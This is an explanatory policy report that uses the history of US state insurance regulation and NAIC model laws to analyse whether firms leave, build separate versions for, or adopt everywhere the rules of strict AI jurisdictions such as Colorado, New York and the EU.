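# AI rules and market exit: what US insurance regulation shows about strict jurisdictions

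## How US states came to regulate insurance, and who now writes AI rules

When a state, country or bloc has stricter rules than a company's other markets (a strict jurisdiction), the company can stop selling there, build a separate version for that market, or follow the strict rules everywhere. Its choice helps determine whether those rules drive firms away or become the standard everywhere in practice. Lawmakers writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now face this question. *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Taft, recounts that after Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, many people in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect.

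Most AI laws are too new to show how firms will respond. US insurance regulation has a much longer record, and insurance resembles AI in some useful ways. Insurers sell a promise rather than a physical product, and they calculate what keeping that promise will cost. A company can do most of this work once, at its head office, and sell the resulting policy in many states, as most large insurers do. But each state licenses insurers separately and writes its own rules, so for more than 150 years insurers have been deciding state by state whether to comply, adapt or leave.

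### From *Paul v. Virginia* to the McCarran-Ferguson Act

New Hampshire created the first state insurance commissioner's post in 1850, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2017), and other states soon followed. The early regulators dealt mostly with out-of-state companies. Only four of the 61 insurers doing business in Texas in 1874 were Texan, and according to the Texas Department of Insurance's own history, most of the early local companies went bankrupt or were taken over by out-of-state competitors. To protect its policyholders, a state therefore needed power over companies from elsewhere, which the Constitution did not clearly allow.

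A Virginia law of February 1866 barred out-of-state insurers from doing business there without a licence, which the state gave only to companies that deposited bonds worth $30,000 to $50,000 with its treasurer. Virginia required no deposit from its own insurers. Samuel Paul, a Virginian who had become the agent of several New York fire insurers, offered to meet every requirement except the bonds. The state refused him a licence, he sold a policy anyway, and a court in Petersburg fined him $50. His lawyers argued before the US Supreme Court that Virginia was denying New Yorkers the equal treatment the Constitution promises to citizens of other states, and that it was regulating interstate commerce, a power the Constitution gives to Congress.

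Justice Stephen Field rejected both arguments in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paul v. Virginia* (1869). A corporation, he wrote, is not a citizen. It exists under the law of the state that chartered it and can do business in other states only with their consent. They may exclude it, confine it to certain localities or demand security from it: "The whole matter rests in their discretion." On commerce, Field reasoned that a fire insurance policy is a contract that takes effect only when the agent delivers it in Virginia, so it is a local transaction governed by local law.

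After 1869, each state could set its own conditions for insurers to enter its market. The Court had decided only that Virginia's law was valid, not whether Congress could also regulate insurance. But lawyers and judges came to read Field's remark that issuing a policy "is not a transaction of commerce" as answering that question too. In *New York Life v. Deer Lodge County* (1913), the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the 1869 ruling, partly because the states had by then built a body of legislation on it.

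The power to set terms of entry led to quarrels almost at once. States passed retaliatory laws, which impose on an outside insurer the same burdens that its home state imposes on insurers from elsewhere. George W. Miller, New York's insurance superintendent, invited his counterparts to a convention in New York City from 24 May to 2 June 1871. The convention's secretary, Henry Olcott, wrote in his *Official Report of the Proceedings of the National Insurance Convention* (1871) that Miller wanted to lift the burdens which "retaliatory state legislation" and capricious officials had placed on insurers. Olcott counted twenty states at the convention. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which dates its founding from this meeting, put the number at 18 in a 2021 anniversary release.

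Olcott also asked marine insurers how state laws affected them, and one reply resembles the complaints about Colorado. J. D. Jones, president of the Atlantic Mutual company, argued that merchants could insure a sea risk in Germany, England or France as easily as in New York. He said insurers under local burdens would lose business to competitors free of them, so local rules tended to "repel from the state all the capital" in the trade. He wanted each insurer to report only to the superintendent in its home state, and every other state to accept that official's certificate. Jones was arguing for his own company's interests, and marine insurance was the most mobile kind, whereas a shopkeeper in Petersburg could not move the shop to a state with lighter rules. The states did not adopt his remedy, and an insurer that sells in thirty states still needs a licence from each.

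The convention gave the regulators a standing body through which to coordinate, but it did not change the law on who could regulate. The NAIC still has that coordinating role. Its governing members are the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories. They draft model laws, but a model law binds nobody until a state enacts it.

Federal prosecutors disrupted this arrangement in the 1940s when they indicted the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, its nearly 200 member companies and 27 individuals under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The members controlled 90 percent of the fire insurance that shareholder-owned companies sold in six southeastern states. According to the indictment, they fixed premiums and agents' commissions and boycotted insurers, agents and customers who refused to cooperate. The defendants did not deny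 that the Sherman Act outlaws such conduct, but argued that it did not apply to them because insurance is not commerce. The trial court agreed, considering itself bound by *Paul* and later cases that followed it.

In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* the U.S. Supreme Court (1944) reversed that decision by four votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion noted that only 18 of the member companies had their home office in any of the six states, while 127 had theirs in New York, Pennsylvania or Connecticut. Between 1931 and 1941 local agents collected $488 million in premiums and sent most of it out of the region; $215 million came back as payments for losses. Black concluded that such a business did not run in "48 distinct territorial compartments". He pointed out that the earlier cases had all concerned the validity of state laws, and none had required the Court to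 rule on the power of Congress. The Court held that Congress could regulate insurance that crossed state lines and had already done so in the Sherman Act.

If insurance was interstate commerce, a state tax or licensing rule might be an unlawful burden on it. Black tried to reassure the states that their long-standing laws could survive where Congress had not legislated to the contrary, but many people still worried that the ruling had undermined the states' authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance Regulation*.

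Congress responded nine months later with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of March 1945, now a short chapter of the U.S. Code, *Regulation of Insurance* (2023). The Act begins by declaring that state regulation and taxation of insurance are in the public interest, and that courts are not to treat the silence of Congress as a barrier to them. Ordinarily, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Under McCarran-Ferguson, however, a federal statute does not override a state law enacted to regulate insurance unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance".

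Under a separate clause, the federal antitrust laws would apply to insurance after June 1948, but only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law". This gave every state a strong reason to regulate, since federal enforcers could act wherever it did not. The Sherman Act applied to boycotts and coercion throughout.

In the 1945 Act, Congress accepted the power the Court had found it to have over insurance and used it to return regulation to the states. Some accounts, including EBSCO's *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, less accurately describe the Act as overturning the Court. Before 1944, the states regulated insurance because the Court thought Congress could not. Since 1945 they have done so with Congress's permission, which Congress can withdraw piece by piece. In January 2021 it brought health insurance back under the antitrust laws, with a few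 exceptions for shared data and standard forms.

### What a state insurance regulator controls

Most state insurance regulation consists of four kinds of rule. The first is licensing. With limited exceptions for unusual risks, an insurer needs a licence from each state in which it sells, and the state can refuse, suspend or revoke that licence. Regulators also review policy forms, the standard texts of insurance contracts, and some states have written the forms themselves. In 1927 the Texas legislature gave its commissioner the power to issue uniform forms.

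Rate regulation is state control over the prices insurers charge, often by requiring approval in advance. Texas gave a state board authority over fire insurance rates in 1910 and gave its commissioner a veto over car insurance rates in 1927. Solvency rules require insurers to hold enough capital to pay future claims and to open their books to examiners. States tend to tighten these rules after insurers fail. Between 1954 and 1958, 23 Texas insurers went into receivership, and the legislature responded with at least 16 bills, some of which raised the minimum capital and strengthened the examination laws.

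These rules differ in how far their effects reach beyond the state that sets them. An insurer can use one policy form in Texas and another in Ohio, but its solvency depends on its business in every state.

### The AI rules in force or on the way

Congress has passed no general AI law, so US states have moved first. The European Union legislates for its 27 member countries together. The table lists the rules most useful for comparison with insurance. "Frontier" models are the most powerful; New York's law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

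| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Personal data, including data that firms use to train or run AI | Has applied since May 2018 |
| AI Act, EU | AI systems by level of risk, plus general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots | In force since August 2024; duties arrive in stages, and those for high-risk systems are postponed |
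| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, EU | A voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | Published July 2025; open to signature |
| SB 53, California | Safety disclosures by frontier developers | In effect since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety disclosures, incident reports and registration by frontier developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open |
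| AI Act (SB 24-205), Colorado | AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring | Repealed before it took effect; a narrower law, SB 26-189, follows on 1 January 2027 |

State AI rules changed a good deal during 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and the revision brought it into line with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Chip Dispatch reports in *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) that the state opened its registration portal in November and that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

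A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI law on 27 April 2026, as Emily Scace reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 20 November, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan was still telling privacy professionals in *A view from DC* (2026) to prepare for that date.

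### Where insurance and AI part ways

An insurer cannot lawfully do business in a state until the state licenses it. The regulator can therefore influence the company before any harm occurs. Exits are also visible, because an insurer that gives up its licence or stops writing policies usually has to give notice. An AI developer normally needs no such permission. It can serve anyone with an internet connection, and the authorities act afterwards, through fines and lawsuits.

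New York has come closest to licensing AI developers. Under the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's insurers. But the statement covers little more than the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, whereas Virginia's 1866 law required insurers from other states to deposit bonds before they could get a licence. New York developers write their own safety frameworks, and the state can seek penalties if they don't follow them.

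Insurance and frontier AI also differ in where their risks fall. Much insurance covers something that cannot move, such as a house on a particular coast, and the house and its owner remain when an insurer pulls out. State rules on prices and coverage mostly protect people inside the state. The harms that worry frontier AI lawmakers are not tied to one place. New York defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and none of that harm has to occur in New York. The same model serves users in Albany and Austin, so AI is more like Jones's ships than a shop in Petersburg. Colorado's law, which focuses on decisions about individual consumers, is closer to ordinary insurance regulation.

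The largest legal difference between state insurance regulation and state AI regulation comes from a 1945 statute, in which Congress protected state insurance laws from accidental preemption and told courts not to treat federal silence as a barrier to them. States' general AI laws have neither protection. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order does not itself preempt anything. Congress could preempt those laws with one clause. It came fairly close in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, then voted to remove it.

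The NAIC lobbied against the moratorium, and four of its officers argued in Route Fifty's *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* (2025) that it threatened the spirit of McCarran-Ferguson even though it did not single out insurance. The wording of the 1945 Act might have protected state insurance laws for exactly that reason, since a general AI statute does not obviously "specifically relate" to insurance. The officers evidently did not want to rely on that protection, which a later Congress can always override if it is explicit enough. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes the NAIC's continued opposition to federal preemption. Any protection under the Act covers only laws that a state passes to regulate insurance, so it would not extend to California's SB 53 or New York's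 RAISE Act.

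## When a firm leaves, sells a separate version, or adopts one standard

A firm that faces a strict rule in one of its markets, whether in insurance or AI, has to compare four amounts. V is the profit it makes in the strict market before spending anything on the rule. F is the cost of complying, such as lawyers, testing and changes to the product. D is the further cost of keeping a separate version for the strict market, such as a second production line or a subsidiary with its own staff. L is what the firm loses in its other markets if it sells the strict version everywhere, either because that version costs more to make or because customers there like it less.

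A firm that leaves earns 0 from the strict market. A firm that sells a separate version there earns V − F − D, and a firm that adopts one standard earns V − F − L. Both subtract F because a firm that stays has to comply either way. So the firm stays if V exceeds F plus the smaller of D and L, and a firm that stays adopts one standard if L is less than D. This simplifies the choice described in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), in which a company facing EU rules decides whether to stay in the market and then whether to sell one product or two.

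The table works through three cases, in millions of dollars.

| Case | V | F | L | D | Leave | Separate version | One standard | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large strict market, small loss elsewhere | 100 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 50 | One standard |
| Large strict market, large loss elsewhere | 100 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Separate version |
| Small strict market, large loss elsewhere | 60 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 0 | −20 | −30 | Leave |

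When L rises from 20 to 60, the firm still stays, but it stops applying the rule in its other markets. When V then falls from 100 to 60, it leaves. Roughly, whether a firm stays depends on the size of the market, and whether it applies the rule elsewhere depends on how easily it can separate its markets. A state with a big market can therefore keep every firm without changing anything outside its borders.

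It's only rough because L depends on how much business the firm does elsewhere. Suppose selling the strict version everywhere would reduce a firm's profit in other markets by 2 percent, and building a separate version would cost between $20 million and $60 million. If the firm earns $1 billion in other markets, it would lose $20 million, so it adopts one standard. If it earns $3 billion, it would lose $60 million, so it builds a separate version. The strict market's share of a firm's total business therefore affects whether a rule spreads as well as whether the firm leaves.

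V also differs from firm to firm, while much of F is the same for all of them. In *Quality Misallocation, Trade, and Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2022) model product rules as a fixed cost that every firm selling into a country must pay. The rules in their model push out the firms least able to pay it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US rules on company accounts after the Enron scandal, seems to have had a similar effect. In *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley compared American listed firms with foreign firms outside the Act's reach, looking at how often private buyers rather than listed companies took them over. Their results suggest that the Act led small firms to leave the public markets in its first year but had little effect on larger ones.

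Leaving has its own costs, which the zero in the table ignores. Until 2007, foreign companies had great difficulty ending their registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When the Commission eased the procedure, departures jumped, according to *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*. A low number of exits may therefore mean only that leaving is difficult. The same study found that the companies that left had been growing more slowly and needed less capital than those that stayed, so Sarbanes-Oxley was probably not their only reason for leaving. An insurer that leaves a state still owes claims on the policies it sold there.

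### Waiting, threatening and company-wide rules

In the table the firm knows F exactly, but a firm facing a new rule often doesn't. Suppose V is 100, L is 20, and F will be either 30 or 110, with equal odds. A firm that launches now and must bear F either way expects to earn 100 − 70 − 20 = 10. A firm that waits for the regulator's guidance earns 50 if F is low and stays out if it is high, which averages 25. Waiting is better if the delay costs less than 15.

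A delay of this kind can look like exit, but the firm may not object to the rule and may only want to know what it requires. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that some firms would take longer to bring products to the EU. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform gives the example of Threads, Meta's competitor to X, which Meta released later in the EU because an EU competition law limited its use of Instagram data (*If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, Competition Policy International, 2025). Better guidance would not have helped much, because the limit itself was the obstacle.

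A firm may also leave, or say that it will, to get the rule changed. The threat is weak if the firm would lose a lot by carrying it out. In the table's first case the firm gives up 50 by leaving, while in the third it gives up nothing. But lawmakers can usually only guess at F, which the firm knows far better and has an incentive to overstate.

A firm that makes money under the strict rule can still have good reason to leave. Suppose it earns 10 a year if it stays and would earn 40 under a softer rule. Leaving for a year costs it 10. If the state gives way, the firm gains 30 in each later year, or 300 over ten years. If it can return cheaply and win back its customers, leaving is worthwhile even if the chance of the state giving way is only slightly above one in thirty. A firm that sells in many states may gain more, because its exit could also influence lawmakers in the others.

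If a firm leaves but its rivals stay, customers switch to them and the state has little reason to yield. Firms that leave together can do much more damage, but agreeing to do so is legally risky because the Sherman Act's ban on boycotts still covers insurers.

Meyers reports that technology companies often threatened to leave the EU or withhold new services, and that until recently many of them backed down. His explanation fits the model well. A manufacturer that leaves Europe can sell its goods elsewhere, but an online service costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, so a company that leaves has no stock to divert and loses the revenue. Meta gets 22 percent of its revenue from Europe and Apple 24 percent. Insurers are more like manufacturers. They need capital behind every policy, and an insurer that leaves one state can use that capital to back policies in another. Other things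 being equal, lawmakers should take an insurer's threat more seriously than a software company's.

A strict jurisdiction can also rule out the separate version by making entry depend on how the firm behaves in all its markets, as New York does with life insurers. Under such a company-wide rule, the firm adopts one standard if V − F − L is positive and leaves if it is negative. The firm in the table's second case, which would have earned 20 by selling a separate version, now adopts one standard and earns 10. If L were 80 instead of 60, one standard would lose the firm 10, so it would leave. Because every firm that would have kept two versions must now either adopt one standard or leave, a company-wide rule is less risky for a state with a large market than for a small one.

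Kalyanpur and Newman (2018) argue in *Mobilizing Market Power* that a state's influence depends on where it draws the legal boundaries of its market as well as on its economic size. The EU drew a wide boundary when it required airlines to buy emission permits for the whole of any flight that took off or landed in Europe. Only 9 percent of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace. Foreign governments objected, and the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

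### California's cars

Economists and politicians had long worried that competition for business would push governments to relax their rules, a process known as a race to the bottom. In *Trading up* (1995), David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the opposite process, in which countries and states move towards stricter rules as trade between them grows. He called this the California effect.

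His main example is car exhaust. When Congress took control of vehicle emissions, Los Angeles had terrible smog. In 1967, Congress let California go further than the federal standard because the state had shown "compelling and extraordinary circumstances" that set it apart from the rest of the country (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Other states can't write their own standards, but they may choose between the federal standard and California's, as the guide *California* on TransportPolicy.net explains.

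About a dozen states chose California's standards. By 2019 they and California accounted for about a third of US car sales, according to a Stanford publication on the American West, and carmakers did not design vehicles for different standards, so California's rules had become the national ones in practice. In the model's terms, V was a third of the national market, and designing every car twice (D) cost more than fitting cleaner equipment to the remaining two-thirds (L). Because there were only two standards, each state that joined California added to V without forcing carmakers to build another version, whereas an insurer may face different rules in every state.

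California's car standards spread partly through federal regulation. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) found that California had usually led the federal Environmental Protection Agency in setting car standards, and that its 1990 low-emission programme helped shape today's federal standards. Once a standard is federal, a carmaker can no longer choose whether to apply it nationwide.

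But California also has car rules that manufacturers don't follow nationwide. Resources' *Can State Level Regulations Help Reduce National Emissions from Passenger Vehicles* describes a rule in California and 14 other states that requires a minimum share of each manufacturer's sales there to be plug-in or fuel-cell models. A manufacturer can meet a local sales quota by sending more electric cars to Los Angeles and fewer to Houston, so D is close to zero. And if a federal standard limits the average emissions of the manufacturer's whole national fleet, selling more electric cars in California lets it sell dirtier ones elsewhere. California regulates the same industry in both cases, so the difference comes from how it wrote the rule.

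Statistical tests of the effect have had mixed results. The evidence is fairly good for cars. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found that developing countries exporting more cars and parts to strict countries tended to have stricter emission standards themselves. Saikawa (2013) studied 129 countries and found a race to the top among poor countries as well as rich ones. Outside the car industry, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, used state data on the cost of pollution control from 1977 to 1994 and concluded that California played "at best a minor role", even among its immediate neighbours. That is roughly what the model predicts, because much of that spending goes on factories, and a company can run a factory in Nevada under Nevada's rules whatever it does in California.

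### Bradford's five conditions

Vogel showed that strict rules sometimes spread, and Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, asked when they do. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) applied the idea to the European Union, and *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives a shorter version of the theory. Bradford distinguishes the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies voluntarily follow EU rules worldwide, from the de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules into law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect. A company that has already paid to meet the EU's standard has an incentive to lobby its own government for the same rule, so that rivals who sell only at home have to pay too.

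Her theory has five conditions: a large market, regulatory capacity, a preference for strict rules, targets that cannot easily move, and standards that firms cannot easily divide between markets.

V stands for market size, and Bradford points out that it varies by company and industry. An EU directive on recycling old cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers, who sold many there, adapted to it.

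The table omits the option of staying and ignoring the rule. A firm that does so earns V minus the penalties it expects, or all of V if nobody enforces the rule. Regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them, makes this option expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung add that it can also lower F, since companies spend less on complying with a clear and well-made rule.

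A firm that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too, which is why the strictest rule can become the common standard. But each extra demand tends to raise F, and often L, until firms build a separate version or leave. If two jurisdictions are each stricter on a different point, a firm that can't divide its markets may follow the stricter rule on each point, and so do more than either government requires.

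Bradford calls a target inelastic if it can't escape a rule by moving. Consumers mostly stay where they live, so a company that wants to sell to them has to follow the local rules. Capital moves much more easily. If the EU taxed financial trades heavily, traders could do business in another financial centre. Shipowners can likewise choose which country's flag to fly. In the model, when the target is mobile, a firm can leave the jurisdiction and keep much of V, so exit is worth far more than 0. J. D. Jones's 1871 complaint about marine insurance rested on the same point.

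Non-divisibility is the comparison of D with L. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says it "does the most analytical work in the theory". The obstacle to dividing markets can be economic or legal. Dow, a US chemicals company, announced that everything it made would meet the EU's chemicals rules wherever it was sold, because companies of this kind found it too costly to make different products for different markets. The obstacle was legal in 2001, when the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US authorities had cleared the deal. Two companies can't merge in one country and remain separate in another, so D was in effect infinite.

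In other cases, separate versions are technically difficult to make. Bradford's example is Google, which found it hard to isolate its European data and adjusted its operations worldwide. She adds that new technology may overcome such difficulties, and companies that dislike a rule have a reason to develop it. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung ask whether a rule affects the foundations of a system or only its surface. A developer can add a notice to the start of a European chat for almost nothing, but if a rule governs a model's training data, the developer may have to train a second model. They expected parts of the EU AI Act to spread for reasons like this.

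When a firm can cheaply treat jurisdictions differently, each jurisdiction's rules affect only what the firm does there. Film distributors used region codes to sell DVDs on different terms in different parts of the world, and an employer can give its French staff longer holidays than its American ones. Bradford also puts car emissions in this group. This is consistent with Vogel's account of California, because she is writing about regions of the world, for which manufacturers already use different technologies, while the California case concerns a single national market. In insurance, a company can easily vary its policy forms by state, but it has to set up another company to separate its capital.

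### Partial copying, other causes and races downward

Companies seldom adopt or reject a law as a whole. Meyers writes that several of the largest technology companies follow at least parts of the EU's data protection law everywhere. As of January 2025, Meta had not offered the paid subscriptions it introduced in response to that law outside Europe. After EU antitrust decisions, Microsoft made versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Google changed its listings for shopping sites, but both limited the changes to the EU. But when the EU required a common charger, Apple began to drop its own iPhone connector worldwide. The model can account for this if each requirement has its own D and L, but then a statement like "the EU's privacy rules have gone global" is too broad to test.

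Customers' opinions can also make L negative. If Europeans get a protection that people elsewhere want, a company that withholds it elsewhere may damage its reputation, so it may adopt one standard even when a separate version would cost nothing. Meyers notes that the effect reverses when a rule annoys people or makes a product worse.

It's also hard to tell why two places have the same rule. Saikawa found that countries adopted emission standards partly because the countries they exported to had them, as Vogel's theory predicts, and partly because rival exporters had adopted them. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that regulators facing an uncertain technology watch each other and copy selectively, so the EU may learn as much from other regulators as they learn from it. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Information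 Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls the process coercion, arguing that the EU uses trade dependence and enforcement beyond its borders to compel poorer countries to adopt its rules. Bradford replies to this kind of charge that companies adjust reluctantly, but in response to markets rather than threats.

These accounts can all fit the same facts. Meyers reports that 81 percent of the standards set by CENELEC, an EU standards body, are identical to global ones, and he takes this as a sign of European influence. But the overlap would look the same if Europe had adopted standards written elsewhere. A company that behaves identically in every market might also have done so without any rule. The best evidence of a Brussels or California effect is a company changing its conduct outside the strict jurisdiction, in the direction the rule requires, soon after the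 rule takes effect.

Rules can also converge downward, but only through government action, because no firm can lawfully bring a laxer standard into a strict market. A government may relax its rule to keep firms, or a higher level of government may override it. Bradford accepts that this can happen where what is being regulated can move elsewhere, but says that businesses have not moved on a large scale to places with lax pollution rules or low taxes, as was feared. Scholars of American federalism have long disagreed over whether competition between states makes their laws worse or better. *The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson 2020) rejects both answers and argues that competition pushes state laws toward the middle.

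## How model laws spread among the states

Firms leave a state, or build a separate version of a product for it, because its rules differ from those elsewhere. The NAIC's model laws are meant to remove the difference by getting every state to pass the same law. If all fifty states adopt a model, an insurer has no reason to avoid any of them over its rules on that subject. Some models have come close to full adoption within a few years, while others have reached only a handful of states or none.

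### From draft to state law

Under the NAIC's current procedure, which dates from 2007, a subject must pass a two-part test before a committee may write a model law on it (NAIC 2023). The subject must call for a minimum national standard or for uniformity among the states, and the NAIC must commit substantial time from its staff and from state regulators to promoting the model. If the subject fails the test, the committee can instead write a guideline, a statement of good practice that a state may turn into a law, regulation or bulletin. In August 2026 the NAIC issued guidance of this looser kind on licensing pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans for insurers. Missouri's insurance director, Angela Nelson, told the members that it was not a model law and did not set a uniform standard, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and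 Plenary* (2026).

The committee in charge and the NAIC's Executive Committee must both approve a model law project before drafting starts, unless federal law requires the model. Regulators write the text with help from NAIC staff and hold public meetings, where insurers and consumer groups can comment. They have one year plus one national meeting to finish. The draft then needs two-thirds votes of both the committee and the full membership. Commissioners who vote for it commit to spending resources on getting it adopted in their own states. The goal is for a majority of states to adopt the model within three years, "with as few changes as possible".

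A commissioner can only promise to try to get a model law adopted, because it usually needs the approval of a legislature that had no vote at the NAIC. Many models miss the goal. The NAIC's (2026) status report for its March 2026 meeting lists nine models and sets of amendments that members had approved more than three years earlier. Five had reached at least 28 jurisdictions (including Washington, DC, and the US territories), and the other four had reached 16 or fewer. Of the five that spread furthest, four deal with the supervision of insurance groups and one with data security. The other four deal with sales practices or particular consumer products, such as pet insurance.

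### What counts as adoption

The 28 jurisdictions in these counts may have different laws. Each text in the NAIC's *Model Laws* has a page citing every state's version of the model "or similar legislation". The map in the NAIC's *Implementation of Model Act #668* (2026), which covers the data security law, shows state action "addressing the topic of the model". The NAIC says it has not determined whether each state's law contains all the model's elements.

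*Catching Up on the NAIC Data Security Model Law* (2020), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, compares several of these laws. The model partly exempts insurers that already run a security programme under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Mississippi extended the exemption to insurers affiliated with banks, if they follow the federal guidance for banks. Alabama's law protects only certain electronic records, whereas South Carolina's, like the model, has no such limit. An insurer that keeps customers' details on paper therefore has different duties in the two states, although both started from the same text.

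Differences between states' versions of a model law cost an insurer less in data security than in licensing and policy forms. An insurer can use one data security programme that meets the strictest version everywhere, but each local change to a model on licences or policy forms adds another rule to follow.

### A study of 197 model laws

*The market for model laws* (Alexander, Grace and Luo, 2025), a study of 197 NAIC models supported by an NAIC grant, provides the most systematic evidence on why some models spread. Luo had earlier found that states adopted some models widely and others barely at all, according to Le Moyne College's *Faculty Research Spotlight* (2021).

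The researchers used an algorithm to infer the network through which the laws spread. Such methods start from the date each state adopted each law. If one state adopts a law a year after its neighbour, that may be a coincidence, but if it does so with dozens of unrelated laws, the algorithm infers that the neighbour influences it and links the two. The finished network is the set of links that best accounts for all the dates.

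Alexander and her colleagues found that the NAIC was at the centre of this network and that its influence increased over time. Some of that centrality is expected, since every model starts at the NAIC. The growth is more informative, because the NAIC was already the source of the models when the period began. It is consistent with states increasingly taking models straight from the NAIC instead of waiting to see what other states did.

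States were more likely to adopt a model law if it was simple, if it differed from laws they already had, if the NAIC had recently amended it, or if they needed it for accreditation, the NAIC's certification of state insurance departments. The states' own characteristics had no significant effect on adoption, but states followed others that were close to them geographically or ideologically.

Two problems weaken these results. Neighbouring states may pass the same law because the same events prompted them, such as the failure of an insurer that sold in both, and a method based on adoption dates can mistake this for influence. The accreditation result may also partly reflect reverse causation. Before the NAIC makes a model compulsory for accreditation, its committee receives a statement of how many jurisdictions have already adopted it, so a model may become compulsory because it was already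 popular.

### Accreditation and the solvency laws

Several large insurers failed in the mid-to-late 1980s, and a congressional inquiry into the failures began in May 1988. According to the NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026), state regulators started designing their own accreditation programme that September. They agreed on standards in June 1989 and began certifying states against them in 1990. The states wanted to show that they could correct the weaknesses Congress had exposed in their regulation.

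The programme assesses the state's insurance department, not its insurers. A state must have laws or rules on 22 subjects, including examinations, minimum capital, investments, reinsurance and the supervision of insurance groups. On some subjects it must have the NAIC's model or something "substantially similar", and on others a comparable regulatory framework is enough. A state can comply through a regulation or an administrative practice instead of a statute. Every five years a team, usually of three to eight people, spends several days at the department, and NAIC staff check its compliance each year between visits. A committee of commissioners can then put the state on probation, or suspend or revoke its accreditation.

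The NAIC cannot fine a state or override its laws, but if a state lost accreditation, most of the burden would fall on insurers based there. Every state examines the insurers it licenses, but it may accept another state's examination report if that state's department was accredited at the time. An insurer that sells in thirty states could face many repeat examinations if its home state lost accreditation. Insurers therefore have good reason to lobby their home state's legislature for the laws the NAIC requires. The NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* now lists all fifty states and Washington, DC, as accredited.

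Two sets of amendments to one model law come close to a controlled test of how much accreditation matters. The law, the Insurance Holding Company System Regulatory Act, governs groups of companies that include an insurer. In late 2020 the NAIC added a calculation of the whole group's capital and a test of whether it could raise enough cash in a crisis. In the summer of 2021 it added provisions on receivership, the process in which a state takes control of a failing insurer. The NAIC's *New or Revised Financial Solvency Regulation-Related Model Laws and Regulations* (2026) records that states needed the 2020 amendments for accreditation from 1 January 2026, while the 2021 amendments were acceptable but optional. By March 2026, 49 jurisdictions had adopted the 2020 amendments and 28 had adopted the 2021 ones, a gap far larger than an eight-month head start would explain.

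The same comparison looks much weaker for the regulation that accompanies the Act. By March 2026, 32 jurisdictions had adopted its 2020 amendments and 29 had adopted its 2021 amendments, although the accreditation standard covers the regulation too. The programme's flexibility may explain this, since a state that has changed its statute may be able to meet the rest of the standard through administrative practice.

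A new accreditation standard also needs 60 percent majorities in the committee and in the full membership, and it takes effect at least four years after it is proposed. This may be why solvency models can look unpopular at first. In December 2016, ThinkAdvisor reported that the holding company act had the most adoptions of any recent NAIC model, with only 14 states, and that the five recent models on insurers' finances averaged seven each.

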